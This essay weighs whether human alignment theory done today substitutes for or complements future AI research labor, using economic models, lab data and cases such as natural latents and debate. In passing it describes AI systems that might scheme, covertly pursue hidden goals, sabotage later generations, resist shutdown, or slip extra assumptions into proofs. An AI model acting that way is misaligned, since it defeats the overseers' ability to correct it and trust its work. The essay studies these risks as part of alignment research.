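# Human alignment theory today and AI research labor tomorrow: substitute or complement?

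## What are alignment theory and AI research labor?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It exists because developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback instead of programming their behavior line by line. A system that scores well in training may have learned the intended goal, or only something that matches it on the training examples. People can often tell which by watching today's chatbots and coding agents, but they may not be able to with a system more capable than its overseers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely test such a system by placing it where it could do serious harm and waiting to see whether it does. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

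Much alignment research is empirical: people train models, test them and study their internals. Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical part, which produces definitions, problem statements, partial results, proofs and counterexamples. AI research labor is research done by AI systems, measured by its output and cost. AI systems already do a good deal of research, the amount is growing fast, and several laboratories want to use it for alignment. People who do or fund alignment theory therefore face the question of whether today's human work will lose value once AI labor is cheap, or gain value because it gives AI systems something to work on.

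### What theorists produce

Agent foundations, the branch of theory that studies goals and decision-making mathematically, gave the field a definition of *corrigibility*. Roughly, an AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it or shut it down, even where its goals give it a reason to resist. Researchers can use the definition to ask whether a particular design is corrigible, though the definition alone doesn't produce a corrigible system. The first attempts to write corrigibility into an agent's goals mathematically ran into a problem, because an agent that gains nothing from shutdown tends to resist it and one that gains from shutdown tends to cause it.

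In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on theory, posed a well-known problem about an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera. The system may have inferred internally that the diamond is gone, even though everything on the screen looks fine. The problem is how to train the system to report what it has inferred rather than what a person watching the screen would believe.

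ARC's more recent work on estimation has produced a partial result. The usual way to estimate a network's average behavior is sampling, which means running it on many random inputs. ARC's researchers want to derive the estimate from the network's internal structure instead, partly because sampling can miss behavior that is rare and dangerous. They have found fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems expressible as expectations of random products (the average value of a product of random quantities). These problems are still some way from estimating the behavior of a large trained model. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its methods for simple networks with random weights.

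The counterexample comes from debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Researchers later found a case where this fails, and anyone who wants to use debate now has to deal with it. A dishonest debater makes an argument with a great many steps, at least one of them wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion does not follow but cannot find the wrong step, and the judge cannot tell this argument from a long and sound one.

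### The plan to automate alignment research

The idea of using AI to align AI has been around for some years. Bowkis and colleagues set out a version of it step by step in order to criticize it. In their version, AI agents come in numbered generations, starting with Agent 0, and each is more capable than the last. People first satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent 1. The work ends in a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, and it joins the workforce that studies Agent 2.

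People hand over more of the work with each round. Early on, the agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor the outputs of other models, while people choose the targets and research directions and assemble the safety assessment. Later, the agents also propose new research paradigms and new measures of success, and they assemble more and more of the assessment. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the human researchers by then resemble a funding body that reads the results of its grants. Inventing paradigms and measures is a large part of what theorists do now, so in the plan's later stages AI does theory as well as experiments.

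The chain requires that Agent 0 not be scheming, because a scheming Agent 0 can sabotage everything after it. The steps must also be small. The hope is that each generation can align the next if the next is only a little more capable. The definition of scheming matters too. Under the definition above, an agent that sometimes cheats on a test can still count as non-scheming, while a narrower definition in the literature counts only systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. An agent could count as scheming under one definition but not the other. This is one reason a project that consists mostly of running experiments still depends on conceptual work.

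OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which the company expects to be able to do safety and alignment research too. The company says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned systems that improve themselves.

### How much research AI does already

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the people's. The ratio measures running time, not output, so an agent that makes no progress in eight hours adds as much to it as one that solves the problem. Over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the *successful* agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

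Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, grades its own AI research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research organization Epoch AI. Claude reached the second-highest level, "leads", for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to *AI's role in building AI surging?* (Mint, 2026). At that level, the AI system can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic placed none of the work at the top level, where the system would also identify the problem and decide what to do.

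Both companies are reporting on their own work, and both have products to sell. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (Business Today, 2026), the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

The nearest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index have been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that by October 2026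 most of the acceleration was due to AI, chiefly to people using it as an assistant. METR's assessment is a better source than a company's own blog post, but outsiders cannot verify it because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, but progress has increased by far less. Part of the gap is probably because the model is new, and part is probably because people are poor judges of their own speed and overestimate it. Some of it also likely comes from an effect OpenAI describes from its own experience, where the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort as automation proceeds and come to limit overall progress.

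These numbers cover AI research and development in general, much of it code and experiments, and none of them measures alignment theory. METR's estimate of faster progress concerns "well specified tasks", as quoted in KSL (2026), *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Most of the labor also goes to work other than safety. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven part. Even those percentages are a rough guide, because some safety research, most obviously theory, relies on human expertise and needs little computing.

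### Framing and execution

*Framing* means turning a vague concern into a precise question whose answer would matter. *Execution* means answering that question by proving something, writing code or running experiments. In the diamond example, the vague concern was that an AI system might know things it does not tell its users. Framing it meant finding a situation where the honest answer differs from the answer that satisfies a human viewer, and where ordinary training would reward both. Execution could then begin, with one person proposing a training method and another looking for a case in which it fails.

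Most theoretical work mixes framing and execution. A failed proof often sends the theorist back to repair the definition, so framing is rarely finished before execution starts. The distinction still matters because current AI labor is spread unevenly across the two. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on through building and running to communicating results. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced. Text volume is a poor measure of planning, since a good decision can fit in one sentence. OpenAI provides better evidence when it says that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

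Execution and framing both include hard-to-check tasks, though these are more common in framing. Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is crisp, but deciding whether it applies to a real model is fuzzy. Much of execution is fuzzy too. An agent that probes a model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the test and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Fuzzy tasks become troublesome, and count as hard to check here, when human judgment about them is also *systematically* flawed, so that asking more people does not help.

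### Substitutes, complements and marginal value

The *marginal value* of an input is the gain from one more unit of it, which here means one more unit of theory funded today. Marginal value can be low even when total value is high. For example, the first clear definition of a problem may be worth a great deal and the tenth very little. An input is a *substitute* for another if its marginal value falls when there is more of the other, and a *complement* if its marginal value rises.

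Suppose a woman is rebuilding her garden and expects a large, cheap crew of diggers next spring. She has one free weekend this autumn. If she spends it digging a trench, her work is a substitute for the crew's. They would dig the same trench for almost nothing, and the more diggers she can get, the less her weekend's work is worth. She could instead map the water pipes, which would complement the crew's digging. The map becomes more valuable as the crew grows, because a larger crew will dig more trenches and have more chances to break a pipe.

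Whether a piece of alignment theory is a substitute for AI research labor or a complement to it depends on what AI systems can do by the time they reach the same problem, and on whether anyone can tell good framing from bad. A proof that takes a theorist a month is a substitute, and a poor use of that month, if an AI system could produce it in an afternoon next year. A clear statement of what needs proving is a complement if it helps direct the work of AI systems, and it might direct thousands of agents. But if AI systems learn to frame problems as well as people do, and as easily as they write code, that statement becomes a substitute too.

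### The decision at stake

Until recently this question rarely came up, because funders and researchers tended to see theory as work for long timelines, in which very powerful AI is decades away and ideas have time to mature. Someone who expected such AI within a few years had good reason to fund work on existing models instead. From late 2024, some writers argued that a theoretical program people leave half-finished could still be useful on a short timeline if AI systems can complete it in months. One objection is that systems able to finish the program might also have been able to start it.

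For a funder, the dispute is about how to spend a limited sum. The funder can pay theorists now, pay for other safety work now, such as testing and monitoring current models, or save the money and buy AI labor later, when the same sum should buy more research. If theory and AI labor are close substitutes, paying theorists now looks like the worst option. If they are strong complements, it may look like the best, though theory would still have to be more valuable than the other safety work.

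Saving money to spend on AI labor later has drawbacks too. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher at OpenAI already uses more than $600 of AI labor a day, or about $150,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest tenth of users go through more than $7,000 a day. Prices for a given level of ability may well fall, but the saver is also betting that capable AI labor will be for sale to outsiders and that enough time will remain to use the results. The philosopher Toby Ord has analyzed this kind of timing problem. Even if theory complements AI labor, that alone doesn't justify paying theorists today, because the theory would be just as useful if it were finished shortly before the AI labor arrived. The case for paying them now also depends on their part of the work taking years and being impossible to rush at the end.

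## When does more AI labor lower the value of earlier theory, and when does it raise it?

In the garden example, a weekend of digging loses value because a large, cheap crew is coming. This assumes that the garden needs only so many trenches. If every further trench were as useful as the first, the woman's trench would be worth just as much after the crew arrived, even though any of the diggers could have dug it. Similarly, a theorist's work doesn't lose value merely because AI systems could do it.

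A small, purely illustrative model makes the missing condition exact. Economists widely use functions of this type, but this application to alignment theory is not taken from a published study, and the numbers are invented.

### A model with two inputs

Let $T$ be the alignment theory that people finish today, $A$ the AI research labor that becomes available later, and $V(T, A)$ the alignment progress the two produce together. The marginal value of theory at a given amount of AI labor is $\partial V/\partial T$. The cross-derivative $\partial^2 V/\partial T\,\partial A$ measures how that marginal value changes as AI labor grows. Theory and AI labor are complements if the cross-derivative is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

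A convenient form for $V$ is

$$V = \left[aT^r + (1-a)A^r\right]^{n/r}$$

The function is easier to read in two steps. The first step combines theory and AI labor into one quantity of research effort, $Q = [aT^r + (1-a)A^r]^{1/r}$. The second turns effort into progress, $V = Q^n$. There are three parameters:

- $a$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on theory.
- $r$, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input replaces the other. At $r = 1$ effort is a weighted sum, and enough AI labor can stand in for any amount of theory. As $r$ falls, the scarcer input matters more. The elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-r)$, so $r = 0.5$ gives an elasticity of 2 and $r = -1$ gives 0.5.
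- $n$, which is positive, is the returns to scale. Doubling both inputs multiplies progress by $2^n$. At $n = 1$ progress doubles too, and at $n = 0.5$ it rises by only 41%.

Write $S$ for the expression in square brackets. Differentiating $V$ with respect to theory gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial T} = n\,a\,T^{r-1}S^{\,n/r-1}$$

and differentiating that with respect to AI labor gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial T\,\partial A} = n\,a(1-a)\,(n-r)\,T^{r-1}A^{r-1}S^{\,n/r-2}$$

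Every factor here is positive except possibly $n - r$, so the cross-derivative has the sign of $n - r$. More AI labor therefore raises the marginal value of theory when $n > r$, lowers it when $n < r$, and leaves it unchanged when $n = r$.

### Why easy replacement is not enough

More AI labor has two opposing effects on the marginal value of theory. First, each piece of theory is combined with more labor, which raises what it adds to total effort. This effect has strength $1 - r$, so it is large when theory and labor are hard to substitute for each other and disappears when they are interchangeable. Second, total effort grows, and if returns diminish, the next unit of effort produces less progress, whether it comes from theory or labor. This effect has strength $1 - n$. Theory loses value only when the second effect is stronger, which means $r > n$.

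When $n = 1$, each unit of research is as useful as the last, so more AI labor can't lower the value of earlier theory, however good AI systems become at replacing it. When returns diminish steeply, more AI labor lowers theory's value even if AI systems are only moderately good at replacing it.

More AI labor raises the value of theory as long as the elasticity of substitution between the two is below $1/(1-n)$, which is 2 when $n = 0.5$. Economists usually call two inputs "gross substitutes" when the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is between 1 and $1/(1-n)$, theory and AI labor are therefore gross substitutes even though more AI labor makes theory more valuable.

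It's hard to say what $n$ is for alignment. Researchers tend to take the most promising problems first, and a thousand agents working in parallel will duplicate some of each other's work. Both suggest a low $n$. But a safety argument with one piece missing may be worth very little, so the last piece could be worth more than the first, and over that range $n$ could be above 1. Two people can agree about how good AI systems will be at theory and still disagree about funding it because they assume different values of $n$.

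### The numbers

The table shows the marginal value of theory as AI labor grows a hundredfold from $A = 1$, with $a = 0.5$, $n = 0.5$ and $T = 1$.

| $r$ | Elasticity | $A = 1$ | $A = 10$ | $A = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

For the last entry in the top row, $100^{0.8}$ is about 39.8, so $S$ is about 20.4. Raising $S$ to the power $-0.375$ gives 0.32, and multiplying by $na = 0.25$ gives 0.08. For the last entry in the bottom row, $S$ is 0.505. Raising it to the power $-1.5$ gives 2.79, and multiplying by 0.25 gives 0.70.

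With close substitutes, theory loses about two-thirds of its marginal value. The usual wording is misleading for the $r = 0.3$ row, where the elasticity is above 1 but theory's marginal value nearly doubles.

In the bottom row, most of the increase comes early, and the value of theory can never go above 0.71. With one unit of theory and $r = -1$, progress starts at 1 and can't exceed 1.41, however much AI labor arrives. The shortage of theory makes additional theory valuable, but it also means that the second million agents add almost nothing to progress or to the value of theory.

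### AI that frames and AI that executes

Treating AI labor as a single quantity ignores the distinction between framing problems and executing the work that solves them. As another illustration, suppose that progress is the number of problems solved, and that someone has to frame each problem before an AI system can solve it. Progress is then limited to the number of problems framed or the number AI labor can solve, whichever is smaller.

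Suppose people have framed 30 problems and AI systems can solve only 20. Framing one more adds nothing, because it joins a queue. If AI capacity grows to 1,000 problems, AI systems can solve all 30 with capacity to spare, so each additional problem people frame also gets solved. The increase in AI labor has raised the marginal value of framing a problem from zero to one solved problem.

Then suppose AI systems learn to frame problems, and produce 1,500 that are as good as the human ones. There are now 1,530 problems for 1,000 places, so one more human-framed problem doesn't increase the number that get a place. If AI systems could frame only 900, there would be 70 places left and another human-framed problem would fill one of them. The change is sudden, and happens once all 1,000 places are filled.

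So the same problem statement can complement AI execution and substitute for AI framing. In the earlier model, framing and execution can't replace each other at all, while human and AI framing are perfect substitutes.

Proofs are worth less than problem statements here. A theorist who proves a result that someone has already framed frees up one place for execution, when 970 were already empty. The exception is a failed proof attempt that leads to a better definition, because then the theorist has also done some framing.

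The result that human framing ends up adding nothing depends on AI framing being equally good and free. Suppose instead that each human-framed problem is worth three AI-framed ones. If someone can tell them apart, one more human-framed problem replaces an AI-framed one and adds the value of two AI-framed problems. If nobody can, and agents pick from the queue at random, it adds about 1.3.

When AI agents frame problems, they use labor that could have gone to executing them. Suppose executing a problem takes one unit of AI labor and framing it takes a quarter of a unit. Each problem that humans have already framed then saves a quarter of a unit. Framing and executing a new problem takes 1.25 units, so the saving is enough to solve a fifth of another problem. The marginal value of human framing therefore falls from one solved problem to 0.2, and it stays there whether there is enough AI labor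 for a thousand problems or a million, as long as good problems don't run out.

### What economists find when machines enter research

Economists have studied the general case, where machines do some research tasks and people do the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the literature to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on the conditions under which automation could make economic growth accelerate. Much of the later work is about bottlenecks. Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

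Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how tight such bottlenecks could be. He treats research as a large set of tasks, which can include defining the question, collecting data and writing up. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget to make the fastest progress. A parameter $\theta$, which plays the same role as $r$ above, sets how much the weakest tasks hold back the whole.

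In his main example, $\theta$ is −1 and a third of the laboratory's budget goes to machines. If the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.25. A factor of 1.5 comes from the machine tasks no longer slowing progress, and another factor of 1.5 comes from spending the machine budget on people instead. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the others need things like telescopes and centrifuges, the total speedup drops to 1.44.

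Widening the range of tasks AI can do speeds up progress far more. If infinitely capable AI also does a quarter of the tasks people now do, progress can speed up at most fourfold, or 225-fold if it does 90% of them.

The same formulas show how spending changes on the tasks that stay with people. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and cost the same per unit of output as people, so the laboratory spends half its budget on people. If the machines become a hundred times as cost-effective, that share rises to about 91%. The case for theory as a complement is that, if framing is among the tasks AI can't do, cheap AI labor makes a well-run laboratory want to spend a larger share of its budget on framing.

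The evidence for $\theta = -1$ is weaker than the arithmetic based on it. It comes mainly from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which found a negative value in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields it covered, with a median of about −1. That study compared teams of people, and how much a weak colleague holds back a team may be a poor guide to how much a shortage of well-framed problems would hold back ten thousand agents.

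Benjamin Jones also makes an exception for pure mathematics and software design, which is important for alignment theory. Nearly every task in these fields is thinking, so he expects that a sufficiently capable AI could multiply progress enormously. Physical experiments slow the other fields down. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, makes a similar point about software, where AI can repeat design and testing thousands of times without doing anything in the physical world.

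Alignment theory doesn't need equipment like particle accelerators, so it resembles mathematics more than drug development. I expect its mathematical parts to avoid most of these bottlenecks. Judging whether a definition captures the original worry is less like writing software, because there is no test suite to run the definition against. Oettl thinks AI augments people who exercise judgment rather than fully replacing them, but this view describes the AI systems of April 2026, and Oettl doesn't estimate how long it will stay true.

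A more recent model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of AI progress that people often lump together. AI can become more efficient, so that the same computing power produces more research, or more capable, so that people are needed for a smaller share of tasks. These have opposite effects for a theorist. A tenfold fall in the price of agents that can carry out research but not frame problems makes a framed problem more valuable, while a new model that can frame problems makes it less valuable. The paper assumes that research tasks are complements but doesn't estimate how strongly, so it helps structure the question more than answer it.

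### When no task needs a person

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what human work is worth once AI can do everything, and extends the analysis to science. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth eventually stalls, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level while the economy grows. In the long run of his model, AI can do all bottleneck work.

In a simple version of the model, human skill and computing power multiply each other before that point, so more computing power makes a skilled person more valuable. Afterwards they add, so a person who does bottleneck work is worth the computing power needed to do that work without her. That value, 0.2 in the framing example, is above zero but no longer rises with the amount of AI labor.

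The path to that point matters to a funder. If a skill hasn't been automated because nobody has worked out how, the people who have it earn a premium for their scarcity, then lose it abruptly when AI learns the last of their tasks. If the holdup is a shortage of computing power, the change is gradual. In the abrupt case, framing in alignment theory could keep gaining value for years and then lose most of it with a single model release, and a funder who looked only at the trend would get no warning.

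Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do all work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He gives no dates. In his model, a piece of human work can be worth at most the computing power needed to reproduce it. That limit could be very low for theory. If an AI system could produce in an afternoon a proof that takes a person a month, the proof would be worth at most the price of an afternoon of AI labor.

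### Estimates from AI development

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the computing power they use for research. Their data cover 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If it can easily replace researchers, companies should have used a lot more of it per employee as its relative price fell, and the size of that response gives the elasticity.

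The first version of the estimate is 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily. The second version depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and those experiments became more expensive as the models grew. That estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means the two can hardly replace each other. Pricing computing power differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, although the paper describes the results as qualitatively similar.

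Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are rough. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two sources may separate research from training differently. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimate if it were by the same factor throughout, because only changes over time affect the estimate, but there's little reason to be confident that it was.

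Suppose the elasticity estimate of 2.58 were correct and also applied to theory and AI labor. Then $r = 0.61$, and more AI labor would lower the value of theory if $n$ is 0.5 but raise it if $n$ is 0.7. Even a precise elasticity therefore wouldn't tell us whether theory gains or loses value unless we also knew $n$.

In any case, the elasticity is for a different pair of inputs. Whitfill and Wu's model adds human and AI researchers together, assuming that AI is a perfect replacement. That is reasonable for studying whether a shortage of computing power would stop AI from rapidly improving itself, but it assumes an answer to whether human theory and AI labor are substitutes. Computing power is also the input that theory uses least.

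Cunningham and colleagues call those findings inconclusive, and their own paper covers more possible bottlenecks, including human labor, computing power and data. Human labor becomes the bottleneck if AI agents can help with only some parts of research, for example because they lack "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Additional AI labor then adds less and less to research progress.

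One of their examples has the same structure as the framing problem. An AI developer's training process has two necessary parts, and AI can improve only one of them. If both parts start out using the same amount of compute, making the AI-assisted part infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Progress speeds up, then stalls until AI starts helping with the other part. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. If that holds for alignment research too, the hard-to-check work will lag, including much of framing.

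Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, respond to complaints that AI agents pick only the low-hanging fruit by comparing an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. On that picture, theory loses value in order of difficulty, starting with routine lemmas, and a hard open question keeps its value until AI agents can solve it.

To gauge how fast AI labor will grow, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They estimate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, to raise research productivity by 15%. They put the actual figure since early 2025 at about 9% at most, by spreading a fourfold speed-up over the 16 points between two Claude models. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's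 own staff, and they think it is very likely too high. They also think the return per point has been rising, so the threshold may not be far off. If AI progress crosses it, $A$ could go from 1 to 100 sooner than a funder expects, and the right-hand column of the table would matter sooner too.

### From AI development to alignment theory

All these estimates need a measure of output. AI development has several, such as the computing power needed to reach a given benchmark score. Alignment theory has no comparable measure, because counting theorems doesn't show whether a laboratory has the right definition of corrigibility.

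Most of these models also assume that people and machines work side by side, whereas theory done today will already be finished when the AI labor arrives. Growth economists use a parameter, $\varphi$, to describe how earlier research affects later research. In Benjamin Jones's model, the speed of progress is research effort multiplied by $Z^{\varphi}$, where $Z$ is the progress so far. If $\varphi$ is positive, earlier results make later research more productive, so they are worth more the more research follows. If $\varphi$ is negative, earlier researchers have mostly used up the easy discoveries, and their results are worth less the more research follows. The sign of $\varphi$ is therefore a second test of whether earlier theory is a complement or a substitute.

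Economists have mostly studied whether $\varphi$ is below 1, because that determines whether constant research effort can sustain a constant percentage rate of growth. It seems to be below 1 for the economy as a whole and for computer chips, but that is equally consistent with a value of 0.5, where earlier results help new research, and a value of −0.5, where they hinder it.

The unit of measurement matters here too. Suppose each *doubling* of progress is worth the same, so going from 10 to 20 is worth as much as going from 1 to 2. A fixed head start then matters less as the total grows, and more later research lowers the value of earlier results whenever $\varphi$ is below 1. I don't see how to choose between the two units without first deciding what alignment progress is for. The first unit fits better if each result prevents some harm on its own, while the second fits better if later results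 mostly refine what people already have.

A survey may be an easier way to get some evidence. To measure how easily computing power replaces researchers, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. Someone could ask the heads of alignment teams the same about well-framed problems and AI labor. If doubling both would gain more than the two separate doublings added together, theory is a complement over that range. If it would gain less, theory is a substitute. The answers would be guesses from people with an interest in the result, but they would at least be about alignment.

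## What can theory written today give to a future AI researcher?

People who take over an unfinished research project usually want to know the open questions, which definitions to use, and what their predecessors proved or tried without success. The argument that alignment theory complements AI research labor is that AI systems will need the same information, and that someone will have to understand the project well enough to put them to work on it.

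### Nesov's argument

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) responds to the common worry that some lines of alignment research won't have time to become useful before very powerful AI arrives. He argues that people may hand alignment research over to AI before then, first to assistants and later to autonomous researchers. They can only hand over directions that someone has made *legible*, meaning clear enough to describe and assign, and earlier human research changes which directions are legible.

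Even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda is useful, because people can put it in a prompt and tell an AI system to work on it. Without one, they have to rely more on the system's own judgment about what to work on, which is uncomfortable while nobody has established that the system is trustworthy.

The better people already understand lines of research, the better they can choose between them and direct AI systems to pursue them. So Nesov thinks partial progress can matter even if it comes only months before AI takes off, and even on problems that people alone would need decades to bring to practical use. He has in mind agent foundations and decision theory, not fields that could plausibly be useful soon anyway, such as interpretability (the study of models' internals) and AI control (getting safe work out of models that may be misaligned). His argument holds even if long timelines are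 very unlikely.

On a short timeline, a research agenda that people can't finish in time is worth nothing until AI labor arrives, and something afterwards. That makes it a complement to AI labor, at least at first. This argument doesn't show how much the agenda is worth, or whether its value keeps rising once there are already thousands of AI agents.

### The natural latents theorem

In at least one case in agent foundations, AI systems have finished something that theorists had left undone. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that have learned to predict the same environment equally well. Each agent explains the environment with its own *latent variables*, quantities that it infers rather than observes. When can one agent be certain of computing its latent variables from the other's? This matters for alignment because people want to translate an AI system's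 concepts into their own.

A coin illustrates their conditions. Suppose it lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and two people each watch a different thousand flips. The coin's bias explains everything the two batches have in common (mediation), and either batch alone is enough to tell what the bias is (redundancy). A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. It is deterministic if the observations determine its value, and stochastic if some randomness can remain. The deterministic version gives cleaner results, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, at least approximately.

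In late summer 2025 they thought they had a proof. About six weeks after they published the key step, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them that the step was wrong. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, then proved a version of the step that measures approximation errors with a different formula. He left open which formula is right.

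About a year after the first attempt, Lorell returned to the problem and, over roughly a month, got frontier AI models to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof shows that the deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic latent's. The failed proof had given a factor of nine, and numerical tests suggest that the true factor is around two. Other people working with AI models have since reduced the proven factor to 96 and extended the theorem to any number of observed variables.

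### What theorists can hand over

In the natural latents case, the models started with a precise question and the definitions it depended on. Mathematics has many more such questions. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI systems have recently settled some of them, including disproving his unit distance conjecture. According to Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving and others launched in June 2026 to work on alignment theory and its automation, people developed the mathematical automation interactively and then let it run on a large set of well-defined problems. Alignment research has begun to produce such questions too. For example, research on heuristic arguments, which underlies ARC's estimation methods, has generated conjectures that specialists in other parts of complexity theory may be able to settle.

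Many alignment topics haven't reached that stage, and theory can help by making a research direction clear enough to choose. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives the example of a model's "persona", roughly the character it takes on. A persona could be a state that the model's behavior tends to settle into, a hidden factor behind many traits, a cluster in the model's internal activations, or something else. Someone who tells a thousand agents to study personas without saying which definition they mean will get answers to several different questions. A theorist who has worked out what each definition implies gives people a reason to pick one, and they can then tell the agents what to study. Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

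Theorists can also tell future researchers where their approaches got stuck. Experiments with people revealed the main known obstacle to debate, the long argument with a hidden error. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates about physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problem. Barnes found and fixed one flaw in the rules after another until she reached the hidden-error problem, which still has no good solution. Irving thinks it could also defeat other methods in which models help supervise models.

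An AI agent with a clear statement of that obstacle can check a new protocol against it before running any experiments. Without one, the agent might never discover the obstacle by experiment, because current models' debates break down after a few turns, before the arguments get long enough for the problem to appear. Knowing about dead ends like this may save AI agents more time than positive results do.

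Partial results save time because a later researcher can cite a proven step instead of deriving it. It's hard to tell how much the models in the natural latents case gained from Lorell's 2025 result. Resolution's founders expect partial results to be most useful in combination. For example, a proof that debate has a safe equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its strategy) is useless if training never reaches it. Learning theory might show which equilibria training can reach, and each result would be much more useful with the other.

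Finally, doing theory trains people who can direct AI labor. A computer can certify that a Lean proof establishes the theorem as written, but someone has to confirm that it is the theorem they wanted, because AI models sometimes add assumptions that make a theorem easier to prove. For the natural latents theorem, another researcher had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture without AI, and could show that the proof covered it. This kind of check takes someone who already knows the problem. Resolution's founders claim more broadly that people learn through long experience and close mentorship which theorems are worth proving, and that AI systems can't yet judge this as well as the best human researchers.

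The natural latents case also shows a risk of precise questions, which can attract a lot of AI labor whether or not the answers matter much. One person who kept working on the theorem said it was a fun challenge but not particularly important to the wider agenda. AI models also did a little of the work of framing the questions. When a participant asked for a stronger form of the theorem, a model found a counterexample and suggested a different strengthening that might be true.

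### A bank of questions

A December 2024 proposal called for theorists to prepare formal definitions and each write a bank of 100 to 1,000 questions for AI systems to work on. It was based on a forecast that this would pay off within two to three months.

That was far too early. Resolution's founders date the rapid improvement in AI coding agents to late 2025, and AI progress on research mathematics to the months before their launch in June 2026. When they announced their first large grant, they wrote that frontier systems had "finally reached the threshold" for nontrivial theoretical progress. They have an interest in saying that AI has reached this threshold, but even by their account it did so about a year and a half after the proposal.

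A missed date doesn't make the preparation useless. Theorists who wrote their questions in early 2025 would have had them ready in 2026, and another year to improve them. The size of the banks is a bigger problem. Lorell's theorem took about a month of his attention. If every question took that long, one theorist would need more than eight years to get through a bank of 100. Most questions would surely be easier, and better models will need less supervision. But as long as people have to supervise the work, adding a hundredth question mostly lengthens the queue, so a theorist would do better to rank the first twenty.

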